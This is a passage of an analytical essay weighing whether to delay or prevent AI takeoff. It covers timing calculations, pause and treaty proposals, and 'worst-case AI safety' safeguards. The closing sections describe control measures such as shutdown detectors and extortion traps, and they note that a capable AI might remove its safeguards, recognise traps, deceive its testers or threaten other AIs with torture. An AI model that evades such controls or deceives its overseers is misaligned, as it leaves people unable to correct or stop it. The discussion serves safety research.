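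For this reason Forethought suggests slowing the "intelligence explosion", the period in which AI speeds up its own development. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect very rapid technological progress even without that feedback, such as a century's worth in a decade, once AI can do much of the work of human researchers. Governments would have to decide what rights to give digital minds and who may own other planets while much else was changing too. A slower explosion would give them more time for all of these decisions.

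The suggested methods include compulsory safety tests for AI that helps develop AI, a limit on how many chips or power stations each country can build in a year, and rules that keep humans involved in decisions. Giving AIs welfare rights, or a right to payment for their work, might also slow takeoff while protecting any AIs that can suffer. All of these methods would lengthen takeoff rather than prevent it. Forethought presents them as early ideas, some of which may prove harmful.

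Forethought warns that a single country or project might gain enough power to control the pace, and then keep that power. A slowdown that raised *a* by one percentage point would leave the upside-focused person worse off if the authority enforcing it also made aligned futures 5% worse. Her total would fall from 40.2 to about 39.

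## What delay costs people alive today

*Astronomical Waste* implies that a ten-year delay loses almost none of the value an upside-focused person cares about. But someone who dies in the ninth year of that delay loses whatever aligned AI could have done for her.

Her loss matters most on a person-affecting view, which counts how things go for people who exist or will exist anyway, not how many happy people are added. Suppose a health service can either save a 40-year-old teacher with heart disease or pay for fertility treatment that would bring a child into the world. The teacher would live another 40 happy years and the child 80. Someone who adds up happy years would pay for the treatment. On a person-affecting view, the service should save the teacher, because she would otherwise lose 40 years, while nobody loses anything if the child is never conceived.

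By Bostrom's figures, about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If aligned AI would cure disease and ageing, it could save nearly all of the people who would die during each year of delay, about 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion. A one-year delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.76 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by more than seven points. The upside-focused person could accept a ten-year delay that lowered it by only one in a hundred million.

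### The break-even rule

Suppose a person has *l* years left if takeoff never happens and *L* years if it goes well, and that takeoff has a probability *r* of killing her at once. With takeoff she can expect (1 − *r*)*L* years, which is more than *l* if *r* is below 1 − *l*/*L*. If *l* is 40 and *L* is 1,000, takeoff increases her expected years at any risk below 96%.

This assumes that a successful takeoff would certainly bring the cures. If it had only a 10% chance of doing so, and otherwise left her with her 40 years, she could expect 136 years from success and the limit would fall to 71%. With a 1% chance, the limit would be 19%.

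Each extra year of life may also be worth less than the one before. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Drawing on estimates from health economics, he assumes that the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. A thousand years are then worth about 11 times as much as 40, instead of 25 times, and the highest risk of death worth accepting for the longer life is 91%. Someone who thought a thousand years only twice as good as 40 would accept a risk of no more than 50%.

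The rule treats death as the worst possible result. Replying to Bostrom's post on the forum LessWrong, cousin_it objected that many near misses would end in inescapable servitude, for example if powerful people aligned AI with themselves and ruled over everyone else forever. Suppose failure meant a thousand years of misery, and a miserable year was 50 times as bad as a happy year was good. The person with 40 years left could then accept only a risk below 2%.

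Her gain also doesn't entitle her to take the risk on other people's behalf. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. A patient can refuse surgery, but nobody could opt out of a takeoff that might kill everyone. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, objected that the analysis lets a utilitarian planner choose when to operate and ignores the patient's preferences. Bostrom replied that one can work out how choices would affect people's interests without settling who should decide.

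### How long to wait

The rule compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, so it ignores the possibility that the risk may fall while people wait. In his paper on optimal timing, Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that after a successful launch, everyone would face the same yearly risk of death as a healthy 20-year-old today, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching now is then better than never launching at any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

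To find the best date, let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly risk of death before launch, 1 in 40, and *m*<sub>1</sub> the risk afterwards, 1 in 1,400. Let *s* be the rate at which safety work reduces *r*, the risk that a launch kills everyone. Waiting a little longer makes the launch more likely to succeed, which is worth *sr* of the long lives at stake. It also costs about *m*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *r*) of them, because some people who would have survived the launch die before it. After a small adjustment for the time people live during the wait, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to:

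*r* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *s*)

If the risk falls by 10% of its current level each year, *s* is about 0.105 and the launch should go ahead at a risk of about 19%. Starting from 50%, that takes 9.4 years. These are some of the delays that Bostrom calculates:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Starting risk 99% |
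|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

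The longest waits are justified when the starting risk is high and safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. A long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast, and achieves too little to be worthwhile if progress is very slow.

The table probably overstates the harm of waiting. Its yearly death risk of 1 in 40 would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. Most people with decades left to live are unlikely to die in the next year. If the starting risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, using the actual death rate in the formula justifies delaying the launch by about 11 years instead of 8.1 months, until the risk is about 6%. The justified delay would be somewhat shorter, though still a matter of years, because people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged.

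### What makes the best delay longer or shorter

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. If the value of future years falls by 3% a year, the 1,400-year life expectancy is worth about 33 years and the 40-year one about 18. The highest risk at which launching at once is better than never launching drops from 97% to 44%. Waiting also does less harm, because the people who die before the launch miss extra years that they value less. With a starting risk of 80% that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's recommended delay grows from 14 years to 76.

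A better life after launch shortens the delay. If each year after launch would be twice as good as a year now, with the same discounting, the delay falls from 76 years to 27. Allowing for the falling value of extra years raises it to 32. For a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the delay stays between about 7 and 11 years under all these assumptions. Under the last set of assumptions, the launch would go ahead with the risk still at about 21%.

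Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. He expects rapid progress when researchers first have a system ready to launch, because they can test it and use it to help with their work. In one scenario such a system is five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for a few months, then by 25% over the following year, and more slowly after that. The best pause after the system is ready lasts about nine months if a launch today would carry a 20% risk, 1.3 years if it would carry a 50% risk, and five years if it would carry a 95% risk.

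In Bostrom's model, it would often be better to shorten the five years before the system exists, if someone could. For a starting risk of 20% or 50%, it would be best to have the system at once and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on his assumption that there will be a burst of safety progress once the system exists. If the finished system could deceive its testers, or its developers had less time to study it than he imagines, rushing through the earlier stage would give up useful years for little in return.

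Better medicine would mean fewer people die during a pause. If death rates fell to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as the system was ready, the best pause in the same scenario would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 years for a starting risk of 50%, and from five years to nearly 14 for a risk of 95%. Someone who wanted more time for safety work could therefore fund research on ageing. One commenter suggested cryonics, which preserves people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics would favour a slower timetable, but noted that hardly anyone signs up. The best pause would be shorter if AI that was close to launch made the world more dangerous, for example by helping people make new bioweapons.

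The best launch date also differs between people. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. By Bostrom's formula, a person with ten years left should want to wait about four months, and one with 60 years left nearly 13 years. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best date earlier. He rejects the view that a life is complete at about 70, which would favour waiting for the sake of the young, partly because old age might no longer bring illness and loneliness. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

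### Whether years of life are the right thing to count

Bostrom notes that his risk figure can also represent the expected share of people who die. His simplest model would then favour a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years each, because that averages 42 years per person alive today. One critic thought that only a small and probably malevolent group would accept such a deal. Bostrom replied that the model shows when launching raises life expectancy, and that it would be highly misleading to call such a risk acceptable on that basis. The reply is fair, but it means the 97% figure offers little guidance on what anyone should do.

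People also want things for others. Kulveit pointed out that they want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom accepts that concern for children and grandchildren favours waiting, but thinks concern for parents and grandparents may roughly cancel it out.

Another commenter, habryka, objected to treating human extinction as no loss beyond the deaths of people now alive. If earlier generations had reasoned this way, he argued, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity might have died out. He also thought practically any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive lived happily until they died. Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on future generations. He was working out the implications of only one part of a more complex moral view. Someone else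 cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in a simple way.

A person can care much less about future generations than about her family and still care enough to change how much risk she should accept. Suppose that the person with 40 years left values humanity's survival as much as *V* extra years of her own life, and that humanity would survive without takeoff. She should then accept a risk only if it is below 1 − (40 + *V*)/(1,000 + *V*). This limit is still 92% if *V* is 40, but it falls to 48% if *V* is 1,000 and to about 9% if *V* is 10,000. We cannot tell from government budgets or a general dislike of extinction which of these figures is closest to what people want.

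### How much risk economic growth could justify

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) considers how long a utilitarian planner should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income adds less to well-being as people get richer, and the planner will accept much more total risk if the AI also lowers death rates.

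Some invented figures show why. Suppose that a year of life at today's income is worth 8 units and that each doubling of income adds 1. Suppose also that the AI doubles incomes every ten years and carries a 1% risk of extinction in each year that it runs. The planner should then run it for 20 years. By that point a year of life is worth 10 units. Running the AI for another year would raise that value by about 0.1, but the 1% risk of extinction would mean an expected loss of 0.1 too. Over the 20 years, the planner accepts an 18% risk that everyone dies.

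If the second doubling of income adds only half a unit, the third a quarter, and so on, no income could make a year of life worth more than 10 units. The planner should then stop the AI after less than seven years, at a total risk of about 6%, and even unlimited wealth would not justify a risk above 20%. He could accept a risk of up to 60% if the AI also doubled everyone's remaining years, because a second 40 years of life can be worth as much as the first, whereas additional wealth is worth less and less.

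*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to cases where the economy also grows without AI and where a pause makes AI safer. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in his code, which had picked options that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. After the correction, a pause is the best option in the model for some of the values he tried.

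*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025) lists a follow-up paper on how much people should spend to reduce the existential risk from AI. With the first set of invented figures, it would be worth giving up about 5% of all future income to remove a one-time 1% risk of extinction. If spending can remove that risk without slowing AI down, people alive today can face less risk without waiting longer for cures.

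### Harming people or failing to help them

All these calculations count a death the same whether someone causes it or fails to prevent it. In the comments on Bostrom's post, two readers disagreed about whether a delay would cause deaths or fail to prevent them. One argued that anyone who blocks a cure for cancer harms the patients who then die of the disease. The other replied that a patient can sue the factory whose chemicals gave him cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before finding the cure.

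The first reader thought that force made the difference. Someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head harms the patient, and on this view a government that forcibly stops AI companies from developing cures does the same. The second reader answered that a surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation also harms the patient, without using force. This reader added that forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist, not everyone who might have benefited from her work.

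The first reader didn't see why it mattered whom a patient could sue, since the death was bad either way. The second readily accepted that death harms the person who dies, and that more people would die with regulation than without it, but blamed the disease for the harm. This reader thought that calling regulation harmful unfairly demands a stronger justification from its supporters than they would need for a policy that merely fails to save people.

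A donor who declines to invest in an AI company is like the scientist who retires. If she campaigns for a ban, she is closer to the person with the gun, because she wants the state to stop developers who are willing to work on cures that patients are waiting for. But the surgeon in the example endangers only a consenting patient, while a takeoff would also endanger people who have not consented. A government may stop a dangerous activity even when some people would benefit from it.

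If the launch went wrong, its developers would have killed people. At a 5% risk of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths is 410 million. If causing a death is ten times as bad as failing to prevent one, and a ban only fails to prevent deaths, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.08 percentage points. The threshold would be 0.76 points if the two were equally bad, and it is also 0.76 for someone who thinks that the ban kills people too.

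## Whether attempts to slow AI succeed or backfire

Thresholds like these are useful only if a campaign to delay AI succeeds and the delay makes AI safer. The donor might pay for years of lobbying that changes nothing, or her campaign might lead to a law that stops only the most careful developers.

### Whether people can hold back a valuable technology

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) observed that people worried about extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it down. Some assumed that holding back a technology would be futile or extreme. Grace replied that societies do it regularly. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued genetically modifying babies, and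 they did not need a treaty to refrain.

Technologies can also be slow to arrive when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind new technology are weaker than people think.

Her examples show that restraint is possible, but she chose cases where it happened. AI already earns companies a lot of money, and governments want it for their armed forces. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe three obstacles to a ban. People do not agree that AI threatens humanity's existence. Companies and governments are strongly tempted to build it anyway. Each developer would keep much of the reward while everyone shared the risk, so a developer who stopped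 would give up the reward and still face the danger from its rivals' AI.

An accident might lead to a ban on AI. Cappelen and colleagues think that a small accident is likely but unlikely to be enough, while one that killed half of humanity would surely lead to a ban but is much less likely. AI would also have to be the obvious cause, and developers would have to be unable to blame an easily fixed fault. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power. But air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars over a million, without leading to similar bans.

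None of these accidents has held back a technology for a thousand years, the sort of period Cappelen and colleagues have in mind. The historical record is therefore more encouraging for people who want delay than for those who want prevention.

### What people could do with the time

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to delay superintelligence mainly to give alignment research more time (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that could last for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

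Some laboratories hope that AI will do much of this research, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and systems strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous.

Governments could also use the time to prepare for mass unemployment or attempts to use AI to seize power. Rival countries could use it to work out how to check on each other. Scher and colleagues argue that this will get harder if countries wait, because AI chips will spread and governments may build secret data centres. An early pause could therefore make a later agreement easier to enforce.

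### When only the careful stop

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose (2023) considers what would happen if one or more Western countries paused AI development and others did not. The least careful researchers would join laboratories in countries without a pause, perhaps remotely. Illegal laboratories would rent computing power abroad. Governments outside the pause would spend more on AI to get ahead. As they caught up, the paused countries would come under pressure to resume, whether or not their safety researchers were ready.

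Suppose a careful developer has a 60% chance of aligning its AI and a careless one has a 40% chance. If each is equally likely to build the first very powerful system, *a* is 0.5, as in the table. If only the careful developer paused, its chance of being first might fall to 20%, which would lower *a* to 0.44. The upside-focused person would then lose 4.8 and the downside-focused person about 0.5.

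Scher and colleagues also think a national pause would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it could gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement binding only the United States and China might last a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to be global. Belrose thinks governments are very unlikely to agree to one, and so concludes that campaigning for a pause is a mistake.

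Grace is less sure that rivals have to race. She imagines two players who each decide whether to build a powerful weapon. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. If that were all, both should build. To make the game more like AI, she adds a 50% chance that any building at all destroys everything that both players have. One player's average results are then:

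| | The other builds | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each player now does best by matching the other's choice. If each expects the other to hold back, neither has a reason to build, and they don't need a treaty to enforce restraint.

With these payoffs, the same is true whenever the chance of destruction is between 45% and 90%. Below 45%, each should build the AI regardless of what the other does. But Grace points out that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building the AI. If destruction meant a loss of 100 units, the lower limit would fall from 45% to about 8%. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, which would be just inside the range.

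The argument works only if both sides believe in the danger. A government that put the risk at 2% would still build, and a rival that knew this should build too. Grace thinks convincing people is easier than it sounds and says she has rarely had trouble discussing the risk with strangers, but a government has more reason than a stranger to hope the risk is small.

Holding back can make sense even when a rival is racing. In another of Grace's models, a developer who puts all its effort into safety has no chance of being first, but its rival benefits from half of that safety work. With some plausible numbers, focusing on safety in this way does more good than trying to win.

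### Sudden progress after a pause

Many proposals would stop companies from training more powerful models but let chip makers keep improving their chips. Belrose notes that the computing power a given sum could buy doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one, and developers could use the whole increase as soon as the pause ended.

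Better algorithms would make the jump larger. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that also continued for ten years, the same money would go nearly a million times as far as before the pause. But researchers would probably find fewer improvements if they could not test them on large models.

A sudden jump in capability is dangerous because developers lose the chance to learn from small mistakes. When each system is only slightly more capable than the last, they can test it with methods and AI assistants they already trust. Belrose thinks almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps, so a pause that caused one could do more harm than good, even after counting the extra years of research.

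Governments could avoid a jump by raising the limits gradually. Belrose doubts that they would keep to a careful schedule, and points out that developers' computing power would still grow faster during the phase-out than if there had been no pause. Governments could also limit chip production, but chips have many other uses, and a long freeze would ruin some very large companies.

Belrose also expects a pause to hurt safety research by bringing back the conditions that existed before the language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Researchers then had nothing like a general AI to study, so they relied on theory and small experiments, and Belrose considers much of that work useless or misleading.

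A pause would not bring them back entirely, because researchers would keep the models they already had. The best model when Belrose wrote was GPT-4, and a pause today would leave researchers with much more capable systems to study. Scher and colleagues think that the hardest problems will probably appear only in systems so powerful that humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, studying weaker models will not reveal those problems, and building stronger ones to find them would be reckless.

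These dangers depend heavily on the details of a pause. One supporter of a worldwide halt, who had financial interests in two leading AI companies, wanted it to cover chips and algorithms as well as training. He was less sure about campaigning for it, because campaigning might lead to a weaker measure. He thought an American law against training larger models would probably do good if it had broad public support, even before other countries joined, because it would show them how serious the danger was. But he expected harm from an executive order that didn't cover chips and algorithms and that the next president would probably cancel.

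He was most hopeful about getting companies to commit in advance to stopping under certain conditions. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is now might still agree on what would justify a halt. This gives the donor a reason to prefer a campaign for a conditional pause over a campaign for an immediate stop, though companies could choose conditions they never expected to meet.

### Whether a pause would create more rival AIs

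In the March 2025 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant warned that a pause might give more groups time to build advanced AI, so that several powerful AIs would exist at once and might fight each other. This danger matters especially to people who want to reduce suffering.

The commenter who had objected to Vinding's claim of equal urgency replied that this would not be a proper pause. During a proper pause, research on general AI would be taboo everywhere, and as few people would work on it as now work on eugenics. The first participant answered that groups could still study existing research and build power stations and data centres, so more of them would be ready to train the most advanced models when the pause ended. The commenter replied that a realistic pause would end only once there was a global consensus to accept whatever risk remained.

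Suffering reducers have the most to lose if a pause leads to more rival AIs, because rival AIs would have reason to threaten each other with torture, and any that treated their workers well would be at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose that a world of many rival AIs would lower the downside-focused person's average score for takeoff from −15 to −40. By her original scores, a pause that raised *a* from 0.5 to 0.6 would gain her 0.8, but she would lose all of this if the pause also made such a world four percentage points more likely. The same pause would gain the upside-focused person 8. If rivalry lowered her average score for takeoff by ten points, she would lose her whole gain only if the pause raised the probability of rivalry from 0 to 100%.

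How much a pause would add to rivalry depends partly on the speed of takeoff. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. In a fast takeoff, that lead might be enough for one AI to gain control before the others were ready, so a pause that erased it could add significantly to rivalry. In a takeoff lasting ten years, there would probably be many powerful AIs even without a pause.

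The commenter's replies are most convincing for a permanent halt, since nobody would then build the rival AIs. They are weaker for a temporary halt, because countries could all agree that it was safe to resume without agreeing on who should do so, and twenty of them might start training on the same day.

A pause could instead reduce rivalry if it ended with a single international project. Finke considers making such a project a condition for relaxing an agreement, with everyone outside it still under the old limits. This would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation, and if the project required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limits in place by refusing. The project could also become much more powerful than any one state. A suffering reducer would then have to hope that the people running it cared about suffering.

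### How a treaty could limit AI

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that tries to deal with several of these problems at once. It would work roughly like this:

1. The United States and China form a coalition and run its executive council. Other countries join for security and access to AI, or because of sanctions if they refuse.
2. Members find the AI chips that already exist and track new ones from the factory. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.
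3. Nobody may train a model using more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. Training that uses between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> needs approval and monitoring, and smaller projects are free to go ahead.
4. Members ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating easier to hide. Inspectors interview researchers, and whistleblowers can report violations.
5. If a country goes ahead anyway, members start with diplomacy and sanctions. They can then use other means to disrupt its work.

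People could keep using existing models under the treaty, but its limit on computation is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the allowed amount.

Limiting computation alone would not work for long. If the amount needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a system that takes 10<sup>27</sup> calculations today would fit under the limit in just over six years. Scher and colleagues therefore include the ban on research, although they dislike it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives decentralised training as an example of research the treaty might have to forbid, because it could undermine compliance checks.

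Aguirre proposes a higher limit of 10<sup>27</sup> calculations in total, and a separate speed limit of 10<sup>20</sup> calculations a second for running a system. He would build much of the enforcement into the chips. A chip could prove roughly where it was by how quickly it responded to a signed message, since no signal travels faster than light. It could connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could also stop working after a certain number of calculations unless the authorities renewed its licence.

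This might need less intrusive inspection, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and a single company makes the machines that print them. But Aguirre accepts that his limits would become harder to maintain as chips and algorithms improved.

An enforcement system strong enough to stop every secret AI project might also be strong enough to oppress people. Belrose thinks the power needed to enforce a global ban would raise the risk of permanent tyranny so much that the ban would do more harm than good. Scher and colleagues answer that the current AI race is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They suggest limiting the inspectors' powers and sharing control among countries. Their answer is more convincing if superintelligence is close, since the treaty would create the inspectors' powers immediately.

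The draft treaty is a conditional pause. Its limits could end once alignment researchers had years of success, experts agreed that their methods worked, and strong controls on misuse were in place. Finke looked at existing arms-control and environmental treaties to see how such an agreement might end, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly had rules for countries that wanted to leave.

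A fixed end date would be easy to check, but developers could spend the last years preparing for a burst of training, which would make a sudden jump more likely. Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years while a new organisation works out conditions for relaxing it. The members would then accept those conditions, extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest-built major AI data centre took to construct. The short notice would let members respond if an outsider began to catch up, but it would also mean that a planned five-year pause could collapse in four months, with several countries racing to make up for lost time.

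### What happened in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work after their systems went beyond the limits of safety tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. These short delays to particular projects show that leading companies will sometimes stop when alarmed, but not that takeoff will come later, since other work and other companies continued.

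In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after further incidents and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. This is a weak conditional pause because the company itself decides when it has met the condition.

The heads of some laboratories want to slow down together. Finke mentions that at the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match that. Coordinating the pace would be a delay, and evaluators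 could support a conditional pause if they had the power to stop a project, but neither company proposed prevention.

The American government has refused to slow AI. President Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press and CBS News. He and six technology companies then signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which is closer to steering AI than to delaying it. This is evidence that the United States won't pause AI early, and stronger evidence that AI won't be prevented, since prevention would require governments to keep refusing AI for much longer.

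The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Scher and colleagues suggest building up to their proposed treaty in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures, so the talks could help prepare for a conditional pause if either government later wanted one.

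## The objection from cooperation, premise by premise

Even if the donor found a campaign that would prevent takeoff, her friends would object that it was uncooperative, because it would take away a future that other people hope for.

This objection has no single source. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay calls altruists' impact without advanced AI "capped", but does not raise the objection there. Cooperation comes up only in a separate note, which sets aside arguments about "power-weighted cooperation" as distinct from moral persuasion.

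Gloor came closer in 2016. One of his examples of controlled AI with bad goals is an AI that maximises happiness and ignores people with other values. He also wanted suffering reducers to promote the idea that people with different values do better by working together. The suffering-focused writer who put the odds against a near-ideal future at about 40 to 1 gave a clear rule in 2018. He wrote that people with downside-focused views should not increase the risk of extinction, and should look for more cooperative ways to prevent suffering. He thought that preventing a deadly pandemic might do slight harm by their values, but still counted it as part of a fair compromise because so many people care about humanity's survival. He wanted the compromise to include extra work against s-risks to make up for the harm.

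That rule concerns extinction, and a ban on advanced AI would not kill anyone. A father who fears extinction because he doesn't want his children to die could welcome a ban. The rule extends to prevention only for people who think a permanent ban would be almost as bad as extinction, as the upside-focused person does.

Applied to takeoff, the objection has four premises:

1. Many people hope for a future that only aligned AI could bring about.
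2. Preventing takeoff would destroy that hope.
3. The donor could reduce suffering nearly as well in ways these people would accept.
4. She has reason to give weight to their values.

If all four premises are true, she should reduce suffering in those other ways instead of trying to make takeoff less likely. Premise 1 is about what people want, and premise 4 is about why that should matter to her. Even if she accepts both, she still has to ask how much prevention would take from other people and what else she could do with her money.

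### What prevention takes away

"Destroy" overstates what one donor could do, because her campaign could only make takeoff less likely. Half of the takeoffs it prevented would have produced an uncontrolled AI, which the upside-focused person doesn't want either, so that person loses 0.49 rather than 0.99 when *p* falls by one percentage point.

The upside-focused person's loss depends heavily on the chance of alignment. If *a* were 5% instead of 50%, that person would lose only 0.04 from lowering *p* by one point, while the downside-focused person's gain would rise from 0.14 to about 0.19. People who think alignment is nearly hopeless therefore have much less reason to call prevention uncooperative.

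Vinding rejects the claim that impact without superintelligent AI is capped. He thinks humans with very good tools could fill space with minds about as fast as a rogue AI, and that they are more likely to do so. He sees no reason why a superintelligence would build much faster spaceships, and expects both kinds of colonists to find the best methods fairly soon by cosmic standards. He also doubts that an AI would keep its goals for millions of years, citing the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that competition would gradually change even an AI's protected values.

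If Vinding is right, people could keep much of their hope without a takeoff, but a suffering reducer would also keep most of her fears. If human colonisation would turn out like an average takeoff, a 50% chance of it would halve both the upside-focused person's loss from a prevention campaign and the downside-focused person's gain. The chance of colonisation would therefore make the campaign less harmful to others only by making it less useful to the donor.

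If aligned AIs often drifted away from their original goals, the upside-focused person might score an aligned future at 50 instead of 100. She would then lose 0.24 if *p* fell by one point. The downside-focused person might gain more than before from the same drop, since an AI that initially cared about suffering could stop caring.

### Worst-case AI safety

The best-developed alternative to prevention is worst-case AI safety, which aims to ensure that if people lose control of an AI, the result contains as little suffering as possible. Gloor expects this to be easier than full alignment because a utopia needs four things to go right: the right group has to build the first very powerful AI, know how to give an AI values, have a good description of the values they want, and avoid many mistakes that are hard to foresee. If each had an independent 80% chance, all four would happen only 41% of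 the time.

Worst-case safety can succeed even when an AI takeoff goes wrong in other ways. If an AI killed everyone and then filled space with unfeeling machinery, that would be a disaster by almost anyone's standards, but a safeguard that kept the machinery unfeeling would have worked.

One such safeguard is a backup goal, which takes over if an AI's main goal fails certain safety checks. For example, if an AI's description of a happy creature turned out to have a loophole, the AI might switch to a goal that gave it no reason to create creatures. People with different values would have to agree on the checks. The switch would also have to happen at the right time, since a false alarm could replace a very good future with an empty one.

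Gloor also suggests choosing harmless goals for early experiments. These goals would be easy to program and hard enough to achieve that they could measure a system's progress, but they would lead to a tolerable result if the system unexpectedly became very powerful. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* adds that developers could design tests that don't require a system to model other minds. A system that models minds in enough detail might create ones that suffer, and it would also be better at extortion.

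Researchers could also work out which ways of building AI have the worst failures and concentrate on those. They would need only enough control over such a system to rule out its worst behaviour, perhaps through a reliable way of interrupting it. Gloor warns that they would have to take care not to speed up the development of dangerous designs while studying them.

Engineers often combine backups, such as a second power generator, with devices that limit the damage from a failure, such as a fire suppression system. The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes that many imperfect safeguards could protect against s-risks in the same way. A separate neural network might detect plans that would cause suffering and shut the AI down. The AI might need permission before creating anything that could feel. Developers could also set traps, such as a fake opportunity to gain internet access through extortion,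 and destroy any system that tried to use it. In another proposal, one team of AIs tries to persuade a human judge to accept a plan, a second team argues that the plan is flawed, and a third argues that it would cause astronomical suffering.

Research on conflict between AIs is meant to prevent wars and threats. Suppose one AI demands a galaxy from another and threatens to torture a billion minds if it refuses. If the second AI never gives in to threats and the first knows this, the first gains nothing by making one. But if the first doesn't know, it might make the threat and carry it out. A well-designed AI would therefore have to refuse threats and convince other AIs that it will. It would also have to distinguish a threat from an ordinary trade offer, and the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that nobody has found a rigorous definition of extortion.

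### How well it might work

The evidence that any of this would reduce suffering is weak. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls the approach mostly theoretical so far and warns that "many, if not all, of the suggestions may turn out to be infeasible". It mentions a Cambridge system that assesses pain in sheep as an example of software that detects suffering. Vets can check that system against what they know about sheep, but nobody knows what pain in a digital mind would look like.

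A very capable AI might remove its safeguards, since each one stops it from doing something that would serve its goal. It might also recognise the traps. The developers most likely to lose control of an AI may be the least likely to install safeguards. Gloor expected backup goals to be easiest to introduce in projects that risk a near miss, because their developers know that things can go wrong.

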